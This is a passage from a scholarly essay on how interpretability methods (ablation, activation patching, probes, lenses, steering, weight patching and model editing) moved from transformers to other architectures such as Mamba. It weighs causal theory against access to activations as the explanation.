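Mediation analysis also let Vig and colleagues compare the neurons' separate effects with their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together produced the full effect of 112.3. They conclude that the neurons reinforce one another. Their metric probably contributes to the gap, because ratios multiply. For example, ten changes that each raise a ratio by 60 percent have separate effects that add up to 6, but a joint effect of about 109. However, they report that their results held under other metrics.

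Vig and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis on five other transformers. Two of these predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, and in both the effect was again concentrated in a few attention heads. Results were mixed for the three models that fill in blanks. In one, the effect was concentrated under one way of scoring the answers but not under another. They remark in passing that much of their methodology will apply to architectures other than transformers, but they don't argue for this from causal theory.

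At about the same time, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, introduced the interchange intervention. They studied how BERT, a transformer, handles negation. "Dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance". A simple algorithm can solve such examples by finding the relation between the two words and reversing the answer if "not" is present. To test whether BERT does something similar, they looked for an activation that stores this relation and copied it from one example into another.

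They had 2,678 examples, so testing every pair at the most promising of 36 locations took about 7 million swaps. They found four groups of examples within which BERT responded to every swap as the algorithm predicts, and the largest had 98 members. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would have been below one in a hundred million.

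Geiger, Richardson and Potts did start from causal theory. They credit the philosopher Thomas Icard with the insight that an algorithm can be understood as a causal model, and they cite Pearl, but they describe their method as "not yet formally grounded". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) supplied formal definitions the following year, so the theory inspired the experiment before anyone used it to justify the method.

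### The same operation under other names

Later researchers often used the same operation without discussing causation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that study the insides of language models. One grew out of natural language processing. The other began with Chris Olah's work on image networks and turned to language models in 2021. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. Many members of this second community look for circuits, groups of components that reproduce a model's behaviour on a narrow task.

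Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. Research on factual recall uses the same step and calls it causal tracing. Circuit researchers had already used path patching before Geiger and colleagues brought it under the theory of causal abstraction in 2023, as a recursive form of interchange intervention.

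Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current mechanistic research rarely refers to causality, even though its name comes from "causal mechanisms". They don't give a count of papers, and a researcher who never cites Pearl may have learned patching from someone who did. Causal theory may still have helped start the practice, but their observation makes it unlikely that each new user needed the theory.

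### Can a method rest on a theory that nobody cites?

Defenders of the causal-theory explanation can reply that interventionism was meant to describe what experimenters already do when they look for causes, not to give them a new procedure. Millière and Buckner connect it with drugs that target particular receptors, light that controls genetically modified neurons, and animals that lack a chosen gene. Biologists did not need Woodward's philosophy to develop these techniques. Similarly, Meyes and colleagues' work can rest on interventionism without citing it, because they changed one neuron, left the others' weights alone and compared the results.

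This reply is right about justification, since a missing citation doesn't show that a method lacks a causal basis. But it makes the historical claim, that the methods needed causal theory in order to spread, almost empty. If every well-run experiment counts as an application of interventionism, no evidence about what researchers had read could count against that claim.

Interventionism also fits very different practices. Hütten and colleagues point out that many machine learning papers use "ablation" for a different kind of test, in which researchers leave out part of a new design, usually before training, to show that the part is worth having. Training can then give every remaining weight a different value, so the rest of the network is not held fixed. An interventionist can still describe the test as an intervention on the design that has its effect through the weights. Because the theory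 fits both practices, it cannot explain why researchers chose one over the other.

A weaker but more substantive historical claim is that researchers reasoned causally without a formal theory, and that this habit helped them take the methods to new architectures. There is some evidence for this. Bau, Zhu and colleagues turned off random units as a control, and Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of neurons because removing one can leave a redundant partner in place. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many early studies of individual neurons used interventions to validate their findings, though few were causal by design. But these are ordinary experimental habits that don't require knowing how to define an indirect effect.

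Some researchers also tried ablation for a reason that conflicts with the causal-theory explanation. Lillian and colleagues expected artificial networks to resemble brains, with functions localised in particular regions and a similar robustness to damage. This resemblance is irrelevant to an interventionist. The analogy also led them to group neighbouring neurons, as one might in the motor cortex. This choice is questionable because the layer they used appears to be fully connected, so a neuron's position in it would have no meaning. They acknowledge that the grouping might be arbitrary.

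### What changed after 2020

Explicit theory had its clearest effect on the values that researchers inserted.

| Study | Network | Inserted value | Reported result | Causal theory cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lillian and colleagues, 2018 | Convolutional robot controller | Zero | Change in movement | None |
| Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018 | Convolutional image generators | Zero or a fixed value | Average causal effect | Holland, Pearl |
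| Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018 | Recurrent translation models | Zero or a value based on averages | Loss of translation quality, success at steering | None |
| Meyes and colleagues, 2019 | Fully connected and convolutional classifiers | Zero | Loss of accuracy | None |
| Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Transformers | Value from an edited sentence | Direct and indirect effects | Robins and Greenland, Pearl |
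| Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020 | Transformer | Value from another example | Agreement with an algorithm | Pearl, Icard |

Both 2020 studies took the inserted value from a specific second input. For Vig and colleagues, this followed from the definition of an indirect effect. The claim that the methods needed causal theory to spread is therefore more plausible for activation patching than for ablation. But Bau, Belinkov and colleagues were already close to patching when they inserted averages, and someone could probably have switched from averages to values from a specific input without reading Pearl.

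Causal theory also gave researchers a total against which to measure a component's effect. Losses of 44.5 points of accuracy and 15 points of BLEU are on different scales, and neither shows what share of a behaviour depends on the component.

Comparison across papers improved less. Mueller and colleagues offer one formula for indirect effects across the field, but they wrote in 2024 that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations and lacked shared theoretical foundations. They also credit Vig and colleagues with popularising causal methods. Belinkov is an author of both papers, so that credit is a participant's view, though the dates are consistent with it.

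Finally, explicit theory made some new methods possible. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns the interchange intervention into a way of training networks. Researchers write down a causal model of the task and train the network until swapping its activations has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variables in the model. Unlike ablation, this method can't be defined without a causal model.

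## How much does access to activations explain?

Training a network to match a causal model requires changing its weights, whereas a probe requires only a copy of the activations. If access explains why methods moved between architectures, the methods that require the least access should have moved most easily, whether or not they are causal.

### Four kinds of access

According to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), in most experiments on trained networks, researchers insert code between the steps of the network's computation to read or overwrite activations, collect gradients or change weights.

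A gradient is the rate at which the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. In the toy network with y = 2m + b, the gradient of y with respect to m is 2. Software can compute the gradients for every activation in one backward pass. Changing a weight is more drastic than changing an activation because it alters how the network handles every input, not only the one under study.

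| Method | What the researcher does | Access needed | Does it estimate a causal effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Predicts a property of the input from activations | Read | No |
| Logit lens | Applies the model's output layer to a middle layer's activations | Read | No |
| Tuned lens | Does the same after a trained correction for each layer | Read | No |
| Jacobian lens | Does the same after a correction computed from average gradients | Read, gradients | Only for very small changes, averaged over prompts |
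| Ablation | Inserts an uninformative value | Overwrite | Yes |
| Activation patching | Inserts a value from another run | Read, overwrite | Yes |
| Amnesic probing | Deletes the information that a probe can find | Read, overwrite | Yes |
| Steering vector | Adds a direction to push behaviour one way | Read, overwrite | It has an effect, but the usual aim is control |
| Attribution patching | Estimates the result of a patch from gradients | Read, gradients | Approximately |
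| Distributed alignment search | Trains a direction so that swapping it changes the output as intended | Read, overwrite, gradients | Yes |
| Weight patching | Copies weights from one model into another | Change weights | Yes |

With attribution patching, a researcher can estimate a causal effect without overwriting any activations. The method multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient. For m in the toy network, this gives (1 − 0) × 2 = 2, which is exactly the effect of the patch. But if the last line were y = m², the gradient at m = 0 would be 0, and the method would miss an effect of 1.

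Access to weights can sometimes replace access to activations. Meyes and colleagues ablated neurons by setting their incoming weights to zero, although they could have overwritten the activations. Changing the weights works for ablation because the inserted value is the same for every input. Activation patching inserts a value that depends on a second input, so a fixed change to the weights can't reproduce it.

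Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets all four kinds of access, while customers of a commercial service usually get none. For the open models that most researchers study, the rows of the table therefore differ in how much work and computing they take, but hardly at all in what the researcher is allowed to do.

### How hooks work

Researchers write most of their networks in PyTorch, a software library that organises a network into modules such as layers and attention blocks. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to a module. Whenever the module runs, PyTorch passes the module's input or output to the hook, which can copy or change it before the computation continues.

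*pyvene*, a library by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), intervenes on a network by using "getter" hooks to save activations and "setter" hooks to overwrite them. A patch uses one of each, and the researcher specifies the layer, component and word position. With about 20 lines of code, Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result of a well-known study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The library also handles convolutional and recurrent networks.

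Very little of the code for an intervention is specific to the architecture. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a hook sets three neurons in layer 16 of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B to 10. Given "The truth is the", the model then produces "lie" rather than "truth". The intervention takes six lines in ordinary PyTorch, or three in their library, NNsight. To do the same in a convolutional network, a researcher would change the module name and the array positions.

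NNsight represents an experiment as a graph of operations and joins that graph to the network's. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an overwritten value can't feed into the calculation that produced it. Pearl's causal graphs normally exclude loops too, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took their definition of a computation graph from Theano, an earlier machine learning library. Software engineers thus arrived at a standard condition of causal modelling because their programs needed it to run.

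Access also helps explain which models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even though much better open models existed. They suggest that the cost and engineering effort of running large models discouraged researchers from using them. Nothing in causal theory favours small models, so this pattern is some of the best evidence for the access explanation.

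Access to activations depends on the software as well as the network. Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, points out that hooks are hard to use in JAX because they rely on changing shared information while the program runs, whereas JAX is designed for functions that change nothing outside themselves. Johnson's library, Penzai, inserts extra layers into a copy of the model instead. The same transformer can therefore be easy or difficult to patch depending on how it is coded, even though its causal structure is identical.

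### Reading and steering recurrent models

In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) took three techniques developed on transformers and tried them on Mamba and RWKV.

The researchers first tested steering. They took pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one with an answer that shows a certain behaviour and one with the opposite answer, and averaged the difference between the two residual streams. Adding this average while the model runs should make the behaviour more or less likely. They expected the method to work on recurrent models without changes for the architecture, and tested it on seven behaviours. The largest change in probability was 0.15 for a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.2 for BTLM, a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data. In both models, steering barely affected sycophancy, the tendency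 to tell users what they want to hear. Among larger models, RWKV responded less strongly than the transformer Llama 2, but more consistently across layers.

Paulo and colleagues then trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next word better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's early layers, however, the lens tended to recover the current word instead of the next one. They attribute this to Mamba's use of the same weights to encode and decode words, a design choice separate from recurrence.

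To test probes, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They trained each probe to recognise correct answers on easy Alice prompts, then tested it on hard Bob prompts, where the model's own answers were false. They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mamba scored higher than BTLM with all six kinds of probe trained this way, and the best probe reached 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. When they used the probes to detect unusual behaviour in a model, however, BTLM scored higher every time, with 0.81 to 0.85 against Mamba's 0.76 to 0.82.

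Paulo and colleagues conclude that most of the techniques they tested work on recurrent models with little or no modification. Causal theory cannot explain why probes and lenses moved, because they only read activations and estimate no causal effect. Paulo and colleagues used steering to find out how far they could push the models' behaviour, and didn't need to define a mediator or an indirect effect. An interventionist could still claim steering as a causal method, because it overwrites activations.

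All three techniques relied on the residual stream that these models share with transformers, so the results do not show that access to activations is enough. A recurrent network from the 1990s would have been a harder test. Paulo and colleagues also left out methods for finding circuits, so their results do not show whether patching would have moved to these models as easily.

### Which activation, and when?

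An ordinary hook can't single out one step of a recurrent network. A typical recurrent network runs the same module once for every item in the sequence, and PyTorch calls the hook each time. If a researcher wants to change the hidden state only after the third of ten words, a simple hook will overwrite it after every word. Wu and colleagues write that this is why earlier hook-based libraries fail on any recurrent or state-space model. In pyvene, each hook tracks the time step and acts only at the step the researcher chose.

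Their claim is too broad for state-space models. Mamba's layers can process all the positions in a prompt together, so a hook on a layer's output runs once and the researcher can select any position from the result. Paulo and colleagues steered Mamba in this way, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso intervened on it through hook points. The recurrent state inside the layer is still difficult to access, because it has a new value at every position and fast implementations compute all these values in one operation without returning them.

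In causal terms, the state after the third word and the state after the fourth are separate variables, even though the program stores both under one name. A researcher who drew the causal graph first would have seen that an intervention needs a time as well as a place, and a programmer would have noticed this when the hook ran ten times. The repair therefore fits both explanations, but it shows that "reading and overwriting activations" does not fully describe the access a method needs.

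Researchers also have to know which activations to examine. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, moved the Jacobian lens from transformers to three generations of Mamba and applied it to both the residual stream and the recurrent states. One of their prompts was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". The Space Needle is in Seattle, which the prompt never names. In one layer's recurrent state in Mamba-2, the lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last position.

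The pattern held more widely, though not for every concept. On problems that test the order of arithmetic operations, the lens scored 0.46 at recovering intermediate results from Mamba-2's residual stream and 0.80 from its state, on a scale from 0 to 1. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable only in the residual stream. A researcher who moved the lens to Mamba and applied it only to the residual stream would have had a procedure that worked but gave incomplete results.

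More access did not always give better control. Wang and Reid changed an intermediate concept, such as Brazil to Mexico in a question about the country's language, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On Mamba-3, one type of edit produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials when they changed only the state, but never when they changed the state and the residual stream together. The same type of edit put the new concept among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials of a simpler task that only required naming the concept. But on questions that required a further step, the models often output the new concept instead of the answer, so overwriting an activation did not ensure that the rest of the network would use the new value as intended.

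*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, by Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), is another example of access to activations not being enough to provide a usable method. Steering in transformers often targets attention heads, which Mamba lacks. Mohan and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly each position influences later ones, used the results to weight Mamba's hidden states, and multiplied selected parts of the activations by 2 or 5. This improved performance by an average of 8.27 percent across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba model, their procedure selected 668 of 768 candidates, or about 87 percent. The improvement suggests that amplifying these activations helps, but it is weak evidence that Mohan and colleagues found the right substitute for an attention head.

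### A causal method that needs weights

Weight patching tests the access explanation because it is clearly causal but needs more than activations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Weight Patching* to find which components store an ability in their own weights. Activation patching can instead credit a component that only passes on a signal from earlier layers.

Sun and colleagues start with two models of the same architecture, a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, and give both the same input. They copy one component's weights from the instruction-trained model into the base model, then measure how much of the difference between the models this removes. They measure that difference by how similar the models' activations are to a direction in activation space that represents the instruction, because the wording of a long answer varies too much to compare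 directly.

On a task that required answering in English capital letters, activation patching picked out attention heads in the middle layers of a Llama model, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little performance. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons produce the signal and the heads collect and route it. The two methods estimate different causal effects, and a researcher could easily mistake their disagreement for an error.

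An interventionist has no reason to prefer activations to weights. Copying one component's weights is a well-defined manipulation with a measurable effect, and we can ask what that effect is in any network that has weights. If a well-defined causal question were enough for a method to move between architectures, weight patching should move as easily as activation patching.

Weight patching has three requirements that activation patching doesn't. The first is a matched pair of models. Activation patching compares two inputs to one model, so it works on any trained network, but weight patching on a new architecture has to wait until someone has trained two suitable versions. The second is a rule for deciding which weights belong to a component. For an attention head, Sun and colleagues copy only two of the four sets of weights, because in many transformers several heads share the others. For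 a neuron, they copy one strip from each of three matrices. Neither rule applies to Mamba's recurrent state. The third is a lot of computing. Testing every neuron exactly in a model with 13 billion parameters took about 20 days on three graphics processors. An approximation based on gradients took 28 seconds, but only about half of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact test.

Sun and colleagues tested weight patching on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, all of which are transformers. The access explanation predicts this, but the method dates only from April 2026, so few people have had time to try it on other architectures.

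Anyone who can attach hooks to an open model also has its weights, so lack of access in the ordinary sense isn't what limits the use of weight patching. The access explanation therefore doesn't cover this case if "access" means the ability to read and overwrite activations. Its defenders could widen the term to include matched models, rules for dividing up weights, and computing time, but that would make the explanation less informative, because it would amount to little more than the claim that easy methods spread faster than difficult ones.

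### Equal access, different answers

Comparing causal methods with reading methods on the same activations can show what the causal methods add. Wu and colleagues made this comparison in Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, using sentences such as "John walked because he" and "Sarah walked because she". At each layer and word position, they trained a linear probe to predict the pronoun. They also used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction in the activations. Swapping the values along this direction between a sentence with a male name and one with a female name should change the pronoun to match.

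The probe was 100 percent accurate at almost every layer and position, while the trained intervention worked at far fewer. Wu and colleagues conclude that a probe can succeed on activations that play no causal role in the task. But they used only 57 names, and a probe with thousands of weights could separate so few under almost any labelling. The intervention was also limited to one direction, so it could fail where the network spreads the information over several directions.

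Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, made a closer comparison, in which every method produced a direction in the same activations for the same target. They also showed why a good probe can point the wrong way. Suppose a researcher describes the activations by directions that vary independently of one another. The weight that a probe gives to each direction is then

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

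where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary least-squares probe has no penalty, so λ is 0. Take one direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, which could be an accident of the sample. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction that hardly varies. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.49 and 0.01.

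They tested this on Llama-2-7B, using people's birth years. They copied the activation's value along one direction from one person's prompt into another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. With the least-squares probe's direction, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. It fell to 7.1 with a penalised probe's direction and to 6.4 with the direction found by distributed alignment search. The least-squares direction was nearly perpendicular to the distributed alignment search direction, while the penalised probe's was within about 26 degrees of it.

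In Llama, the least-squares probe's error rose sharply on new examples, so testing it on them would have exposed the problem. But in a small transformer with a simpler task, the least-squares probe decoded new examples about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, even though its direction had virtually no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by checking which probe worked best as an intervention. A researcher who could only read activations could have trained the same probes but could not have chosen between them this way.

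An older approach is to remove the information that a successful probe found and measure the effect on the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, compared with an accuracy of about 94 percent before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

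| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

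A probe could find the boundaries of phrases quite accurately, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing broad parts of speech lowered it by about 32 points. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of 768 dimensions, and deleting as many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much. They found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the information, though six properties are too few to establish much. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, by about one point. So whether a network "uses" some information can depend on the task, as interventionists would expect, since they emphasize background circumstances.

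In a more recent experiment, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) studied Gemma-2-9B's true-or-false answers when a prompt told it to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large set of features, to compare the features that mattered to a truth probe with the features the model's answer was most sensitive to. Only about 12 percent of the top features were the same. Removing 16 shared features changed 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones.

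Tiwari and colleagues had picked the shared features partly by their gradients, so removing them was likely to have more effect. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12.2 against 8.5 percent. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe still had much more effect than removing random ones, so the probe gave some information about causes in this case, though it was a poor guide to them.

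The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* compares probes with patching in a vision transformer that counts objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from an object's activations with more than 90 percent accuracy, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but patching did change the answer. The researchers used one picture with a single object and another with the same object plus a second one. When they copied the shared object's activation from the two-object picture into the one-object picture, the network's answer changed from one to two.

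Causal theory predicts both kinds of mismatch, and it had been used to predict them for brains before most of this work. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives two examples. In the first, a hidden process affects both a person's response and brain signal A, while signal B affects only A. Signal A helps to predict the response because they share a cause. Signal B also helps, because it can be used to remove the part of A that is unrelated to the response. Neither signal causes the response. In the second example, B causes A and A causes the response. A decoder that already has A gains nothing from B, even though B is a cause of the response. The same reasoning applies to a network if the hidden process is an earlier layer that the probe did not include.

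### Does a better answer make a method spread?

These comparisons partly support the logical claim. Two methods can give different answers from the same activations, and interventionism, unlike access alone, explains why the answers differ and which one bears on what the network uses. But the evidence favours access as the explanation for how widely people use a method, which is a separate matter from the quality of its results.

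Probes and lenses did not lag behind patching in reaching new architectures. They should have if researchers had carried methods over for the value of their results. The first version of Paulo and colleagues' study appeared in 2024, only months after Mamba itself and in the same year that Sharma and colleagues and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso published their interventions on Mamba. Probes have remained popular despite years of warnings, including those of Elazar and colleagues in 2020.

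Compute is a likely reason. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) advises researchers who face a new architecture that probing every layer takes little compute, while intervening on every layer takes a lot. It also shows that probes can miss differences between models that interventions reveal. Probes were almost perfectly accurate at every layer of Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Changing the activations along a single direction had a clear effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon but no reliable effect in BAGEL.

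The value of a result can still influence which methods people adopt, because it affects what their colleagues accept as evidence. Barez and colleagues say in their survey that probing alone generally does not count as mechanistic interpretability, and that researchers increasingly use interventions to check the directions that probes find. Elazar and colleagues framed their own experiment as a counterfactual question, citing Pearl and Mackenzie, although they also compared it with ordinary ablation. Easy access explains why someone with a new architecture can try almost any of these methods, and they might begin with a probe because it takes little effort. Only some form of causal reasoning, formal or not, explains why they would do the extra work of an intervention after the probe had already scored 100 percent.

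## What happened when the methods were moved to Mamba?

Mamba is the closest thing to a test of the two explanations. It appeared in December 2023, when most of the methods already existed, and it performed about as well as transformers of the same size without using attention. Several teams then asked whether tools built for transformers would work on it. The test is imperfect because Mamba also has a residual stream and learns by predicting text from left to right.

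### What a Mamba block contains

A transformer layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Mamba replaces both with a single kind of block, repeated throughout the model.

The block sends the residual stream's vector at each position down two paths. On the main path, the matrix W_a doubles the vector's width. A short convolution mixes each position with the three before it, a nonlinear function called SiLU transforms the result, and a selective state-space step brings in information from earlier positions. On the other path, the matrix W_g and another SiLU produce a gate. The block multiplies the two results number by number. The output projection, W_o, returns the product to the original width, and the block adds it to the residual stream.

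For a single number, the state-space step is

new state = A × old state + B × input
output = C × new state

The model recalculates A, B and C from each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes the step selective. A quantity called Δ controls how much of the old state the model keeps. In a simple case where A is e^(−Δ) and B is Δ, a Δ of 0.1 keeps about 90 percent of the old state and adds a tenth of the input, while a Δ of 3 keeps 5 percent and adds three times the input.

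### Two sites and a missing component

Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They used 400 facts of six kinds, such as the sport an athlete plays or a country's capital. For each fact, they patched the residual stream at every layer and position, as in the Jordan and Pelé example, and calculated the normalised indirect effect.

Patching had strong effects at two sites. The late site is in the later layers at the last token of the prompt. A strong effect there is almost guaranteed, because the patch restores a nearly finished computation at the position where the model gives its answer. The early site is in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, such as "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan". Nothing in the procedure guarantees an effect there. Earlier research had found the same site in GPT models.

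The match was weaker for individual components. In Pythia, the MLP outputs had strong effects at the early site but not at the late one, which suggests that they retrieve the fact. No Mamba component showed this pattern. The output of the state-space step mattered only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer, and the block's full output mattered at both sites. The gate had more effect at the early site than at the late one, but its effects were very weak.

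Sharma and colleagues also restored the clean residual stream at one position while holding one path through the later blocks at its corrupted values. They took this design from a study of transformers and cited Pearl's work on path-specific effects. At the early site, blocking either the state-space path or the gate path weakened the effect, and blocking the full output weakened it most. They concluded that W_o has an important role at both sites and that Mamba's components have less distinct roles than those of transformers. Its layers, however, have more distinct roles. Up to layer 46, the residual stream had strong effects only at the subject's last token, and after that its effect at the prompt's last token jumped to 1.

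The definitions of mediation analysis suggest that the large early-site effect Sharma and colleagues credited to W_o is an interaction effect between the state-space output and the gate. They calculated it by subtracting the separate effects of the state-space output and the gate from the effect of the block's full output. Because W_o is a fixed matrix, identical in the clean and corrupted runs, restoring the block's output is the same as restoring both together, so the subtraction leaves their interaction effect. W_o may still store facts, but this calculation cannot show that it does.

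The block multiplies the state-space output by the gate, so it behaves like a logical AND, and denoising the two inputs one at a time can miss both. The missing early-site component could be partly due to the patching direction. Noising the gate and the state-space output separately in the clean run would help test this. Even with complete access to activations throughout, only the causal definitions make it possible to locate this ambiguity.

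### Finding somewhere to write a new fact

Rank-one model editing, or ROME, changes a model's weights to insert a fact. It treats a weight matrix as a lookup table that turns one vector, the key, into another, the value. Suppose a researcher wants the model to answer "England" when asked which country Emmanuel Macron is president of. The key, k, is the matrix's input at the end of Macron's name. An optimiser searches for a value, v, that produces "England" without disturbing facts about other people. In its simplest form, the edit then replaces W with

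W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix maps k to v and leaves the result unchanged for any key perpendicular to k. The added matrix has rank one because it is the product of a column and a row.

In transformers, researchers apply the edit to the matrix that produces the MLP's output. Mamba has no such matrix, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing the matrices W_a, W_g and W_o at every layer, using 2,000 facts. They scored whether the model preferred the new answer, whether it still did when the prompt was reworded, and whether its answers about similar subjects stayed the same.

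Edits to all three matrices worked in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to W_o gave the best results overall. Edits to W_a in early layers generalized poorly to reworded prompts. Scores for W_g dropped suddenly at some middle layers, although it had seemed a natural substitute for the MLP matrix because its output does not pass through the state-space step in the same block and its effects were concentrated at the subject's last token.

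Causal reasoning helped suggest where to edit, but Sharma and colleagues chose the location by trying every candidate. They also cite research on transformers showing that the best place to edit is not necessarily the place that patching identifies, so a successful edit does not confirm that the fact was stored there. Editing does not fit the access explanation neatly either. It needs gradients and permission to change weights, yet the same study applied both editing and patching to Mamba. Weight patching needs a matched pair of models, whereas ROME needs only one model and a suitable matrix.

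Sharma and colleagues also tested a method that does not overwrite activations. For each kind of fact, they used five examples to fit a linear formula that turns the model's representation of the subject into an answer. These formulas recovered more than half the answers for 10 of the 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

### Cutting the connection between two tokens

Attention knockout was the hardest method to move. In a transformer, each attention head calculates a weight for how much information one position takes from another. Setting the score behind that weight to minus infinity makes the weight zero. This cuts a single connection, such as the one from "Jordan" to the last token of the prompt. If the right answer then becomes less likely, the model was using that connection.

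Mamba stores no such weight, but *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) shows that the state-space step can be rewritten to reveal one. Because the step is linear once A, B and C are known, the contribution of token k to a later token q is

C at q × (every A from k + 1 to q) × B at k × input at k

Sharma and colleagues tried subtracting this quantity. Mamba-2.8b could often still refer to the removed token when copying text or recalling facts.

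The convolution causes the leak because it mixes token k into the next three positions before the state-space step. Subtracting k's own contribution leaves those copies in place, and the SiLU that follows the convolution makes them hard to remove. Suppose token k and its neighbour each add 1 to the sum that enters SiLU. SiLU turns 1 into about 0.73 and 2 into about 1.76. Token k's share of the 1.76 is 0.73 if we count it alone, but 1.03 if we measure how much the output drops when we remove k. Because the two tokens' effects interact, k has no single correct share.

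Sharma and colleagues therefore used a blunter intervention. They replaced a token's activation before the convolution with the average activation over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, which blocked the information that token passed to all later tokens. They tested this on 700 facts, blocking ten layers at a time. Blocking the words that specify the relation, such as "professionally played", in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50 percent. Blocking the subject lowered it most in the very early layers, where the model assembles names made of several tokens, and in layers 43 to 48, where it passes on information about the subject.

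This pattern resembles the one in GPT models. In a transformer, however, knockout can isolate what the final position takes directly from the subject. The substitute used in Mamba also altered every position in between, so Sharma and colleagues write that they cannot make strong claims about the final position's unique role.

Pearl's definition of path-specific effects suggests a more precise experiment. A researcher could run the layer's convolution and state-space step a second time with token k replaced by an average, then replace only the original output at position q with the new one. This would cut every route from k to q inside that step, including those through the convolution, without dividing up the nonlinear sum. It would require an extra computation for each token removed.

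In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can cut single connections in Mamba after all, using a simpler method that sets the hidden attention entry to zero. For the state-space step, this removes the same quantity that Sharma and colleagues had subtracted. They cut connections in nine layers at a time, using 672 facts about which all their models answered correctly. In both generations of Mamba and in GPT-2, cutting the connection from the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer.

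Mamba differed from GPT-2 in other ways. GPT-2 relied on the relation words in its early layers, while Mamba relied on them in its later ones. Unlike Mamba, GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the prompt. Three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models, also transformers, broadly followed GPT-2's pattern, so the differences are more likely due to the architecture than to something peculiar to GPT-2.

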